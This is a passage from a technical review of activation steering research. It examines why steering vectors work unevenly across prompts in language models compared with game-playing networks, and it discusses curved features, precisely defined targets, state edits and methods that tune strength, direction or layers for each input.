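The phase mattered about seven times as much as in the random cylinders, so the sectors are probably real. But it mattered only about one twelfth as much as the position along the axis. On some prompts a bad phase kept raising the loss, while on others a strong enough push produced the concept at every phase.

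The most direct test of unpredictability compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the axis determined the outcome, prompts with similar axes should need similar steering strengths. The correlation between similarity in axis and similarity in strength was −0.034 in Gemma and 0.019 in Qwen, and neither was significant. The Qwen result has a p-value of 0.297, which implies roughly 3,000 pairs, enough to make a correlation much above 0.05 unlikely. Noise could have weakened the correlation, since the strength at which a concept first appears depends on a judge's label for an answer of at most 32 tokens. A cosine over the whole activation could also miss a similarity in the few dimensions that matter.

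Braun's findings, which present steering as predictable, are compatible with the cylindrical hypothesis, under which it is partly unpredictable. Braun predicts which behaviours steer well, while the hypothesis concerns which prompts do. Braun's vectors from different kinds of prompt mostly succeeded on the same datasets but often on different questions. Under the hypothesis, this would be because the vectors have different off-axis parts.

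The two accounts disagree more clearly about the predictors. According to the cylindrical hypothesis, directional agreement should predict steering better than separability, because separability carries no information about the sideways part. The correlations in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* are inconclusive. The signal-to-noise ratio had the higher ordinary correlation in five of the six models, while directional agreement had the higher rank correlation in all six, mostly by small margins.

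The explanations also have different practical implications. Braun concludes that one fixed direction is too simple for some behaviours and that a more flexible method might steer them. If the hypothesis is right, a flexible method would still need to identify which sector each prompt is in. A useful test would measure the angle between the steering vector and each question's own difference, and check how much of the variation in slopes that angle explains.

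### Curved features

Both accounts still describe the target with straight directions. Some features curve instead, and for these a fixed vector can't be right everywhere. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which steers image generators, derives this in two lines. Let $\gamma(z)$ be the path that activations follow as a concept gets stronger, and let $z$ be an input's current position on it. The correct change for a strength $\alpha$ is

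$$\gamma(z + \alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

If the path is a straight line, $\gamma(z) = c + zw$, the change is $\alpha w$ for every input, as with an ordinary steering vector. On a curved path, the change depends on where the input starts.

The days of the week show how badly a fixed vector can do. Suppose a model places them evenly around a circle, and a researcher subtracts Monday's activation from Tuesday's to get a vector for "one day later". Adding this vector to Monday gives Tuesday, but at Friday, on the far side of the circle, it points mostly backwards, and adding it gives a result closest to Thursday. Averaging the steps between consecutive days doesn't help, because all seven add up to zero. The pairs would show no directional agreement, even though the model represents the days well.

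Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied such features in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and fitted a curve through the average activation for each answer. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances on the two:

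| Task | Correlation using distance along the curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues then moved the activations from one answer to another, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the values in between, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between values that weren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any of the days. Both paths end at the same activation, so they differ only in between, which is where a steering vector of moderate strength stops. The experiment replaced activations instead of adding one vector to all of them, and the results were averaged over 16 prompts, so it didn't measure how much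 the effect of a fixed vector varies across prompts.

Curvature should also matter more at high strengths, because a straight path moves further from the curve as it gets longer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found this on artificial data with adjustable curvature, where ordinary steering fell further behind a curved method as curvature or strength increased. *MetaSteer* (2026) concludes more generally that if a concept's representation varies with the input, no single vector can suit every context.

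Curved features would fit the contrast between games and language models quite well. An Othello square is mine, yours or empty, and the change from one state to another is nearly the same vector in every position. But the clearest curved features in language models represent things with an order, such as days, letters and ages. None of these experiments shows that sycophancy or a preference for quick rewards follows a curve. Low directional agreement can't settle the question, because it would also occur if one label covered several separate behaviours.

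## Whether precisely defined targets steer more evenly

The third proposed explanation for uneven steering is that targets in language are vaguer than the contents of a board square. Sycophancy, for example, can mean agreeing with a user's politics or backing down from a correct answer. If a model represents these separately, one averaged vector would suit some prompts better than others, and only precisely defined targets should steer evenly.

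### What a mixed target would look like

Suppose a dataset mixes two behaviours, and a share $p$ of its questions concerns the first. If each behaviour has its own direction, the averaged vector is

$$v = p\,v_1 + (1-p)\,v_2$$

Let each direction add $k$ logits on questions about its own behaviour and $c$ logits on questions about the other, and assume that these effects add up. Steering with $v$ then shifts the two kinds of question by

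$$pk + (1-p)\,c \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-p)\,k + pc$$

With $p = 0.7$, $k = 3$ and $c = 0$, the shifts are 2.1 and 0.9. The slopes would form two humps, both positive. The rarer behaviour reverses only if $c$ is below about −1.3, so the two behaviours have to work against each other. An even mixture would produce only one hump, because both kinds of question would shift by the same amount.

Tan and colleagues found two-humped distributions of slopes for some behaviours, but a vector that favours one answer letter also produces two humps. Also, one of their examples, myopic reward, is a fairly precise target, because the model either prefers the smaller, earlier reward or it doesn't. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would sort the questions by sub-behaviour and check whether each hump contains mostly one kind.

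### Checkable targets in free text

The other prediction, that precise targets should steer well, is easier to test. Fan and colleagues sorted their 150 concepts into three groups of 50. Low-level concepts are mostly surface features, such as emojis, upper case or exactly three bullet points. Mid-level concepts describe how an answer proceeds, for example by expressing doubt or giving a warning. High-level concepts cover personas, topics and overall framing. These are the success rates, averaged over all the strengths tested:

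| Model and vector | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, mean difference | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, probe | 6.9% | 13.2% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, mean difference | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, probe | 14.7% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mean difference | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 10.4% | 24.5% | 21.8% |

Each row uses the same strengths for all three groups, so the groups can be compared even though the rates include many useless strengths. The low-level targets are mostly the easiest to check, yet steering towards them succeeded about half as often. Fan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors capture surface features less well than concepts with richer meaning.

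The groups differ in abstraction, though, which doesn't match precision very closely. Thirteen of the high-level concepts require only that the answer mention something, such as music or a named country, which is easy to check. The low-level group includes a vague target, "a rhetorical device", and a few targets, such as the three bullet points, that Fan and colleagues kept even though they seemed impossible to steer.

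A judge also has less room to be lenient when the target is exact. An answer with four bullet points misses a target of three, while a slightly doubtful answer might still pass as the persona of a sceptical reviewer. This difference in leniency could explain some of the gap between the groups.

Exact targets might also fail because a steering vector pushes in the same direction at every token, even when the target requires different behaviour at different tokens. To write exactly three bullet points, for example, a model has to start a bullet at some tokens, continue it at others, and stop after the third. By contrast, the same change to the activations can be right in every position when the target is to remove a pawn from c2. The game edits may benefit more from this constancy than from their precision.

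Bas and Novak also tested formatting. Their vector for double spacing worked, but their vector for capital letters often did worse than a prompt. When they varied the steering strength, formatting targets reached some of the highest scores and were among the few that improved with stronger steering. They steered only layer 15 and suggest that syntax may be easier to steer in earlier layers.

In their main comparison, though, steering worked well on personality traits, which have no exact test. Both studies report average success, so they show that steering toward vague targets can work well, but not that it works evenly across prompts.

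### Pairs with one-word answers

Questions with one-word answers can be scored without a judge or a long response. Billa built 25 pairs of alternatives for such questions, including the 23 used on the Pythia models. Each pair has about 22 items per answer, placed in four sentence templates.

Besides the steering effect, Billa measured how readable each answer is inside the network. The method applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. For layer $\ell$ and $N$ prompts with correct answers $t_i$, readability is

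$$A(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{t}\,\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_t = t_i\right]$$

where $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the residual stream for prompt $i$ and $W_U$ is the output matrix. This is the share of prompts on which the right word already ranks first among the whole vocabulary. The table shows each pair's highest readability at any layer of Gemma 2 2B, and its largest steering effect:

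| Pair | Peak readability | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Europe / Asia | 41% | 0.198 |
| Metal / wood | 38% | 0.167 |
| Mammal / bird | 42% | 0.132 |
| Plant / animal | 49% | 0.038 |
| Hot / cold | 11% | 0.024 |
| Positive / negative | 13% | 0.019 |
| Even / odd | 27% | 0.006 |
| Dangerous / safe | 0% | 0.001 |

Sorting the full list by hand gives the precision hypothesis some support. Ten pairs are matters of degree, such as hot and cold or dangerous and safe. They raised the target's probability by 0.010 on average, and none raised it by more than 0.024. Eight pairs divide things into distinct kinds, and their average was 0.11. These are the first four in the table, plus even and odd, solid and liquid, singular and plural, and "he" and "she". The remaining seven, such as indoor and outdoor, are harder to classify.

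But the eight pairs that name kinds were also far more readable, at 35% of prompts on average compared with 5% for the others. This may have little to do with precision. A sentence about a country's continent has one obvious next word, while a sentence about a dangerous animal could continue in many ways. If the model was never likely to give a pair's answer, that pair would steer poorly on this test however precisely it was defined.

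Readability predicts the steering effect well across pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because pairs that are never readable also show little steering effect. Among pairs with readability above 10%, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

A precisely defined target can still steer poorly, and parity is the clearest example. Every whole number is even or odd, and the right answer was readable on about a quarter of prompts, but the vector did almost nothing. Billa passed the steering vectors through the output matrix to see which words they promoted most. The target word ranked third for the continent vector and about 15,000th for the parity vector. The parity vector was also only an eighth as long, so it gave a weaker push. Evidently,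 a precise distinction can produce only a small difference between average activations, in a direction that barely promotes the target word.

### Mixed vectors for exact relations

Even when a vector for a precise target works, it may encode more than that target. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made function vectors, the kind Da Silva and colleagues surveyed, for seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals and past tenses. They built each one from open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions, using four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

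Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. To see what this does to steering, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of antonyms with examples of French translation and asked the model to complete "salty". Llama 3.1 70B initially favoured the French translation. These are the effects of the antonym vectors:

| Source of the antonym vector | Largest rise in probability |
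|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", by 56 percentage points |
| French examples | The start of a French word, by 31 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, by 53 points |

The relation is the same in all three rows. Researchers who used only the multiple-choice vector could have concluded that antonyms can't be steered in open-ended text, when in fact that vector mostly steered formatting.

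Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from attention heads that represent a relation similarly in every format. These raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. Their effects were generally smaller than those of function vectors when the format matched, but more consistent when it changed. The two kinds of vector shared none of their five top-ranked heads in any of the four models. So averaging is a problem, as the precision hypothesis holds, but a vector can mix several things even when its target is a single, exact relation.

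### Editing a state or pushing an output

Another explanation for the contrast with games is that the edits do different things to the computation. Suppose a model works out its output from an internal variable $s$ and the rest of the input $m$, so that the output is $g(s, m)$. An edit can change the variable to $\tilde{s}$, or it can push the output directly:

$$\text{state edit: } g(\tilde{s}, m) \qquad\qquad \text{output push: } g(s, m) + \alpha u$$

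A state edit makes the model redo its calculation, so the output depends on $m$, whereas a push $u$ favours the same tokens whatever $m$ is. The push helps on inputs where those tokens are right and does harm where they are wrong, which would look like uneven steering.

The Othello edits count as state edits because the moves that a flipped disc makes legal depend on the rest of the board. Karvonen's single-layer chess edits worked in the middle of the network but not at the end, which suggests that they are state edits too.

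Billa found nearly the reverse for facts in language models. Steering Gemma 2 2B from London towards Paris had no effect at layer 13 of 26, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". Billa's explanation is that the vector pushes the output towards the target word. At this late stage in the network, the output depends almost linearly on the residual stream, and a vector works if the output matrix turns it into that word.

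Trait vectors don't fit either description neatly. CAA vectors raise average scores even when the answer letters are shuffled, so they can't simply push the model toward a fixed output. Neither can Karvonen's skill vector, which changed a chess network's play in many different positions. Both still had uneven effects, so acting through later computation doesn't guarantee that a vector works evenly across inputs.

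### A state edit in a 7-billion-parameter model

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* describes a state edit in a language model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a sequence of moves among eight states and write the state after each move. Part of the state depends only on which moves occurred. The remaining bit also depends on their order, so the model has to keep track of it. The moves followed one of two sets of rules.

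The researchers added a vector at the token where the model had written this bit. The vector was the average difference between activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 dimensions, and it was fixed for each of the eight states. They left the written token unchanged, so the text still showed the old value. They then checked whether the next bit followed from the edited state or the original one, using only cases where the two states lead to different next bits.

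The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move but kept the edited state, the model's answer usually changed to match. In another test, they copied in activations from a real example whose own next step would have given the wrong answer. The model applied the current move in 80% and 90% of cases, so the edit wasn't just supplying the answer. The main results were higher in Mistral 7B, at 93% and 94%.

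These are shares of individual inputs, and they are similar to the 90% to 92% of legal moves after Karvonen's piece deletions, even though this model has at least 140 times as many parameters. Size alone therefore seems unlikely to make steering uneven. However, the researchers had trained the model specifically to write out and use the variable they edited, and a language model learns sycophancy very differently.

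The comparison models are more informative about precision, because the edit worked in only one of the three models though the bit was equally exact in all of them. The original Qwen model and a version trained to give only the final state receive the same bit at the edited token, and a probe reads it there without error, but the same edit left both at chance. They hadn't properly learned to compute the next state from the bit, so changing it had no consistent effect.

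We can't always distinguish the two kinds of edit by their output alone. In the same state-tracking model, a function vector produced the intended next bit on 64% of new examples under one set of rules. But only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions of the successful state edit, and the whole change was more than twice as long as that edit. Later layers may have converted the function vector into the same state, or the vector may have produced the bit in some other way.

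### Steering after the labels change

The researchers also tested function vectors on ordinary word tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5 7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model ten examples with the answers shuffled, then added a vector to restore the task. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and all later layers with those from the correctly ordered prompt.

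The vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the gain from that replacement, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts. When the researchers shortened the vectors to that length, the vectors achieved less than 2% of the gain. Copying in the correct activation at only the chosen layer did no better. The vectors therefore didn't work by recreating the model's normal activation at that point. The model might still represent the task at other tokens or build it up over several layers. The researchers had also picked these two settings because steering worked well there.

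A further experiment comes close to a direct test of why multiple-choice steering reverses. The researchers kept a word task the same but had the prompt assign the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and then swapped the assignment. Let $g_0$ be the change in label 0's lead over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and $g_1$ the change in the same lead when label 1 is correct. They split the effect into two parts:

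$$S = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{2} \qquad\qquad T = \frac{g_0 + g_1}{2}$$

$S$ is the part that follows the correct answer when the labels swap, and $T$ is the part that stays with the same label. A vector that promoted the correct answer would have a positive $S$ and a $T$ near zero. In Qwen, $S$ was −0.32 and $T$ was −1.09. In Llama, $S$ was −0.25 and $T$ was 0.23. Working backwards gives the change in the correct label's lead:

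| Model | Label 0 correct | Label 1 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.41 | +0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | −0.48 |

In Qwen, the same vectors helped the correct answer under one assignment and hurt it by a larger amount under the other. Tan and colleagues call this pattern steerability bias, and here it appears in a task with exact answers. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, so confusion about the instructions doesn't explain the Qwen result. Excluding the pairs each model got wrong made $S$ more negative for both models.

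The test is hard for these vectors because they came from prompts whose answers were words, not labels. It shows that a vector can work on a task without representing "the correct answer" in general. It doesn't show this for CAA vectors, which come from lettered answers.

### A board game inside a language model

If exact targets make steering easy, a language model that plays a board game should be easy to steer. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models to play tic-tac-toe by rewarding correct moves. The strongest, Qwen2.5 1.5B, chose a best move in 72% to 77% of positions held out of training. Its prompts described the board in words, one row at a time.

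They made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the location of one of the opponent's pieces, which changed the best move. They ran the model on one board and replaced the residual stream at the answer position with the activations from the other. When they made the replacement at layer 25 of 28, the model gave the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour.

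This resembles a board-state edit, but with three layers left, the activation may hold the chosen move more than the board. The model found the best move on 72 of the boards without any intervention, so 66 is about as many as simply copying the move could transfer. However, when Nagar and Tan used activations from an unrelated board, its move transferred in only 12 cases. This counts against the copying explanation, because a finished move should carry over from any board.

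To steer the model, they made a mean-difference vector from boards with X to move and boards with O to move, and added multiples of it at six layers while the model generated its answer. The model used different tokens for X's moves and O's moves, so a successful edit would have switched its output from one set to the other. This did not happen at any layer or strength. Large random vectors did disrupt the output, so the interventions were affecting the computation.

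Whose turn it is has an exact answer, and a probe could read it from the model's activations without error both before and after training, yet it could not be steered in this way. Moving the game into a language model removed the advantage that the game networks seemed to have.

A likely reason is that the tic-tac-toe prompt already contains the board. OthelloGPT receives only a list of moves, so it has to compute the board, and later layers depend on the result. The tic-tac-toe model can attend to the prompt text, whose activations the steering may have left unchanged. This would also explain why replacing activations in the middle layers had no effect, since attention could retrieve the original board afterwards. In the state-tracking experiment, the old value also remained in the text, but the researchers edited the activations at the exact token from which later steps read it.

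Nagar and Tan steered only whose turn it was, not the contents of a square, so their study doesn't repeat the Othello edit. A closer test would use a language model that is given only the moves and must infer the board. Researchers could edit one square at the tokens where the model represents it, and count the positions in which the edit changes the model's move correctly.

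## Adjusting the strength or direction for each input

When a steering vector fails on an input, its strength or its direction could be wrong. To find out which, a researcher can keep the direction and search for a strength that works on that input. If one exists, the direction was good enough and only the strength was wrong. Otherwise, either the direction doesn't suit that input or no change at that point in the network can produce the target.

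The search has to leave out negative strengths. A vector with a slope of −0.5 on a two-answer question raises the score by 0.5 at a strength of −1. If the search allowed a different sign for each question, almost any vector, even a random one, would raise the score on almost every question.

### A strength for each chess position

When Karvonen deleted a piece using one fixed strength, about 92% of the larger chess network's moves were legal. When he instead searched a range of strengths in each position for one that produced legal moves, he succeeded about 98% of the time. At face value, these figures imply that about three quarters of the failures came from using the wrong strength.

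Karvonen presents the 98% as an estimate of the upper bound, because the search sees the outcome before it settles on a strength. Luck could also have helped, since the network samples its moves at random. Suppose each move had an 8% chance of being illegal whatever the strength. All five sampled moves would be legal in $0.92^5 \approx 66\%$ of attempts, and at least one attempt in four would succeed with probability

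$$1 - (1 - 0.66)^4 \approx 99\%$$

The search would look almost perfect even though changing the strength had no effect. The actual illegal moves are probably concentrated in difficult positions, where luck helps less, so some of the gain is likely real. Drawing fresh moves at the chosen strength would show how much of it is real.

Karvonen also tried to calculate the strength in advance from the probe's reading. With activations $A$, probe vector $P$, intervention vector $V$ and a target reading $t$, the formula is

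$$s = \frac{A \cdot P - t}{V \cdot P}$$

The edit subtracts the vector, so the new activations are $A - sV$ and the new reading is

$$(A - sV) \cdot P = A \cdot P - (A \cdot P - t) = t$$

as intended. Adding the vector would give $2(A \cdot P) - t$ instead. For example, if the reading for the pawn is 6 and the target is −10, subtracting takes the reading to −10, while adding takes it to 22 and makes the pawn look more present than before.

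Even with the best target, −10, the formula did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a single fixed strength. It steers harder where the probe detects the piece more strongly, which is evidently not the right adjustment for the difficult positions. So a suitable strength may exist for nearly every position, but the probe's reading doesn't show what it is.

### Strength and the length of the game

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked for a pattern over the course of a game. They took the first 25 moves of 500 games and deleted the piece that a 12-layer chess network was about to move. They tried strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and measured how much probability the network then gave to legal moves. At move $x$, the middle of the range of strengths that worked was about

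$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-x}$$

The formula gives a strength of 0.56 at move 1, 0.39 at move 2, 0.33 at move 3 and 0.30 from move 5 on. The strength falls exponentially, but nearly all of the drop is in the opening moves. After the third move, the formula differs from a constant by less than one step of the search.

The first move needed a strong edit, and too much strength did little harm. On every later move, a well-chosen strength such as 0.3 left about 92% of the probability on legal moves, but the edit worked well only within a narrow range of strengths, and that range shrank as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that activations later in a game hold finer information, which a strong edit overwrites.

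The standard deviation of 0.02 reported for the 92% probably describes differences between averages rather than between individual edits, because the result at each move is an average over 500 games. The later study of half a million single edits found a standard deviation of 0.19. Adjusting for the move number therefore fixes a predictable error in the opening but leaves most of the variation between positions.

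### Predicting the right strength in a language model

The same search takes more compute in a language model, because testing each strength means generating a whole answer and having a judge rate it. Fan and colleagues built a classifier, SteerBoost, that predicts from the first six tokens whether the full answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered. It compares the model's activations with and without steering on the same tokens, at several layers.

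For mean-difference vectors, SteerBoost had a macro-F1 of about 0.8 on new prompts for familiar concepts and about 0.7 on 30 concepts that weren't in its training data. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three outcomes equally. SteerBoost identified 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steering. These results are consistent with the proof that a prompt's axis and the vector can't determine the outcome, because SteerBoost also uses the activations' response to steering.

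The classifier's most useful features described the direction in which steering had shifted the activations, while the size of the shift was less useful. This hints that steering strength alone doesn't explain many of the failures, though a feature can predict a failure without causing it.

Fan and colleagues then used SteerBoost to search for a strength on each prompt. SteerBoost ranked the candidate strengths by their predicted chance of success. The model wrote full answers at up to 20 of them, stopping when the judge accepted one. This search found about 98% of the successes that an exhaustive search found, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

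That 98% isn't comparable with Karvonen's figure because it excludes every prompt on which no strength worked. It measures how efficiently the search finds a working strength, not the share of failures that tuning removes. SteerBoost also succeeded more often than the strength that worked best on each concept's training prompts, but that strength was tried only once per prompt.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to accept a failed answer. If it accepted 2% of failed answers, and its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of 45 failed answers with probability $1 - 0.98^{45} \approx 60\%$. The real figure should be lower because neighbouring strengths often produce similar answers. Still, even with a good judge, an exhaustive search can look much better than it is.

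### When a random direction works too

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* avoids the search by learning a rule for the strength. The method, CLAS, keeps a fixed direction $v$ at each layer and computes the strength from the current activations:

$$x' = x + (c \cdot x + b)\,v$$

Training finds $c$ and $b$ for each layer from ten example answers per task. The researchers compared this with one fixed strength and with an earlier method, DSAS, which uses a gate to turn a fixed push up or down. These are the average scores out of 100 on 11 tasks:

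| Model | Fixed strength | Gated strength | Learned strength | Random direction, learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3 | 49.0 | 58.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.1 | 67.7 | 86.5 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4 | 76.6 | 88.0 | 65.6 |

Learning the strength closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score in Qwen, but only 16% in the smallest Llama model. Scores were still 12 to 41 points below perfect.

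The last column casts doubt on the apparent conclusion that much of the trouble was the choice of strength. Random directions scored only 23 to 36 with a fixed strength, but in Qwen, one of them with a learned strength beat the properly chosen direction with a fixed strength. Since a random direction can succeed this way, success with a learned strength doesn't show that the original direction was right.

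CLAS can do this because it adjusts more than the size of the edit. The vector $c$ lets the edit respond to any property of the activations, and the strength can change sign from one token to the next. In one example, the same vector made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative. CLAS repeats the edit at every layer, and together these edits amount to a small trained network.

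The gate comes closer to isolating the effect of steering strength, and it gained at most 2.6 points with these directions. But it was trained to decide when to steer, not how strongly, so this test isn't conclusive either. CLAS also sets a separate strength for each layer, while the fixed method uses one strength for all layers, so part of CLAS's advantage doesn't come from adapting to each input.

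Averaged over the four models, the learned strength gained 34 points on step-by-step mathematics and 22 on translation, but only 1.5 on positive sentiment, and it lost about 5 on ornate vocabulary. Constant steering seems good enough for an overall tone. Tasks that call for different behaviour at different tokens need steering that changes from token to token. The exact formatting targets seemed to need this too.

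### Directions that change between questions

Activations can also provide evidence about direction. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a good fixed vector usually exists, and that most apparent failures occur because finding the right layer and strength takes a lot of compute. They tested 20 concepts on three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and rated each setting by the average of a concept score and a coherence score.

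In one study, each concept had its own search for the best layer and strength, with 50 trials per search. Limiting the search to the 15 layers where the activation differences were most consistent cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no loss in the final score. Testing every concept at the same layer and strength will therefore make some concepts look harder to steer than they are.

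Tuning still left a ceiling, which was lower for some concepts than for others. To explain it, Robertson and colleagues measured a concept's granularity:

$$G = \frac{\text{average cosine between differences from the same question}}{\text{average cosine between all differences}}$$

Each question is put into several prompt wordings, and each wording gives its own difference. If the granularity $G$ is near 1, the direction is about as consistent across questions as within one. If $G$ is well above 1, the wordings give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity scored lower even after tuning, with a correlation of −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variance. The concepts with the highest granularity still scored below ordinary prompting.

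On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction and the prompt wording for 16%. With 100 questions and five wordings, the question's share would be about 20% from noise alone, so the direction does change with the question, but less than the 42% suggests. The tuning was per concept, and the scores are averages over 100 questions, so they don't show how many questions the best vector failed on. The search also chose its settings using the same questions as the reported scores.

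Billa sorted individual failed prompts by the state of their activations. The largest group, which he calls "wrong direction", made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the family of concepts. In these prompts, the activations initially pointed away from the target along the steering vector. The label is misleading here, because an input that starts further from the target might need only stronger steering along the same vector. In another 10% to 27% of failures, small changes to the activations had large and erratic effects, and steering achieved almost nothing. Stronger steering seems unlikely to help with these prompts.

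### Steering along a vector field

If the right direction rotates, a method can compute it afresh for each input. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, train a small network $f$ to score how strongly the activations express a concept, then steer along its gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\nabla f(x)$$

If $f$ were a linear probe, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, its gradient would be $w$ for every input and the method would reduce to an ordinary steering vector. With a nonlinear $f$, the direction depends on $x$. The method uses one network for several layers so that the edits at those layers don't work against each other.

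A simpler version, tried first at one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, pushed each activation towards the average of its 64 nearest neighbours among examples of the target behaviour. For corrigibility and coordination with other AIs, this raised accuracy more than a CAA vector of the same length did, so the gain must have come from the direction. Neither method steered narcissism well.

On seven traits, the full method raised the share of questions that the paper counts as steerable from 53.5% with single-layer CAA to 82.2% in Llama 2, and from 50.7% to 80.1% in Qwen3 14B. For narcissism in Llama 2, the share rose from 50.2% to 87.6%. Adding CAA vectors at several layers raised the share by less than 2 points, so the extra layers alone explain little of the improvement.

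In Llama 2, CAA steered only 49.8% or 50.2% of the questions on three traits, and other methods often had exactly the same two scores. The scores may be low because each vector favoured the same answer letter on every question, which would explain why the two figures add up to 100%. No positive strength could correct such a bias, but a direction that depends on the question can favour "A" on one question and "B" on another.

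Steering still failed on about a fifth of the questions. The gain may not come entirely from adjusting the direction, because the trained network has many more parameters than an average of activations, and Li, Li and Huang didn't search for the best fixed-vector strength on each question. The gain was also smaller in free text, where the overall rating rose from 2.23 to 2.86 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for a fixed vector trained on preferences.

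### Choosing layers for each question

Changing the layers is another way to change the effect without building a new vector. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, chose the layers separately for each yes-or-no question, on six traits and two 8-billion-parameter models. They tried all 4,960 combinations of three layers out of 32 and kept the one that most favoured the matching answer. They then trained a predictor to choose layers from the prompt alone.

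The table shows the average rise in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. It leaves out questions where the model already gave that answer a probability of at least 99%.

| How the three layers were chosen | Llama 3 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every question, without the answers | 20 | 1 |
| Same for every question, using the answers | 24 | 15 |
| By the predictor, for each question | 30 | 15 |
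| By exhaustive search, using the answers | 33 | 22 |

Steering more layers made the fixed choice worse. With five fixed layers, picked using the correct answers, steering corrected 228 wrong answers but made 249 correct ones wrong, out of 2,400 tests. The exhaustive search never made a correct answer wrong, but this was almost guaranteed because it used the correct answer to choose layers and could include early layers, where steering has almost no effect.

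No method, including this search, changed the answer on 155 of the 206 questions (75%) where the model strongly opposed the matching answer. Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that these failures, like the spoiled answers, come from the direction of the push and not its size. They have good evidence for the spoiled answers. In Llama, the fixed layers helped questions whose matching answer was "yes" by 10 to 19 points but hurt those whose matching answer was "no". Their evidence is weaker for the 155 unchanged answers, because they used only two preset schedules of strength and never searched for a better one.

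A classifier that read the same summary of the prompt as the predictor identified the matching answer in about 97% of cases. Some of the predictor's gain may therefore come from choosing layers that push towards "yes" or "no" as required, with little connection to the trait.

### Returning activations to their usual range

Steering sometimes produces the intended concept but makes the text incoherent. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, try to repair the steered activations. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from a Llama model. They mix the steered activations with noise and use the diffusion model to remove it in 20 steps, which brings the activations back towards values that the language model normally produces.

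The repair gave a stronger concept at the same fluency for 500 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder, for three persona traits, and for positive sentiment. Larger diffusion models helped more with positive sentiment. For an "evil" persona, the repair allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at equal fluency, though fluency was only 34 out of 100.

The repair widens the range of strengths that leave the text readable, so it should help on inputs where the text would otherwise become unreadable at a strength just below the one needed for the concept to appear. It can't correct a steering vector that points in the wrong direction, because the diffusion model receives no information about the target. Luo and colleagues report average scores, so the share of inputs that still fail after the repair is unknown.

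### Chess and language compared

The results after adjustment differ a good deal between the two domains:

| What the researchers adjusted | Failure with a fixed setting | Failure after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Strength for each chess position, with hindsight | About 8% of moves | About 2% |
| Strength at each token, by a learned rule | 26 to 49 points of shortfall | 12 to 41 points |
| Direction for each question, by a trained network | 47% to 49% of questions | 18% to 20% |

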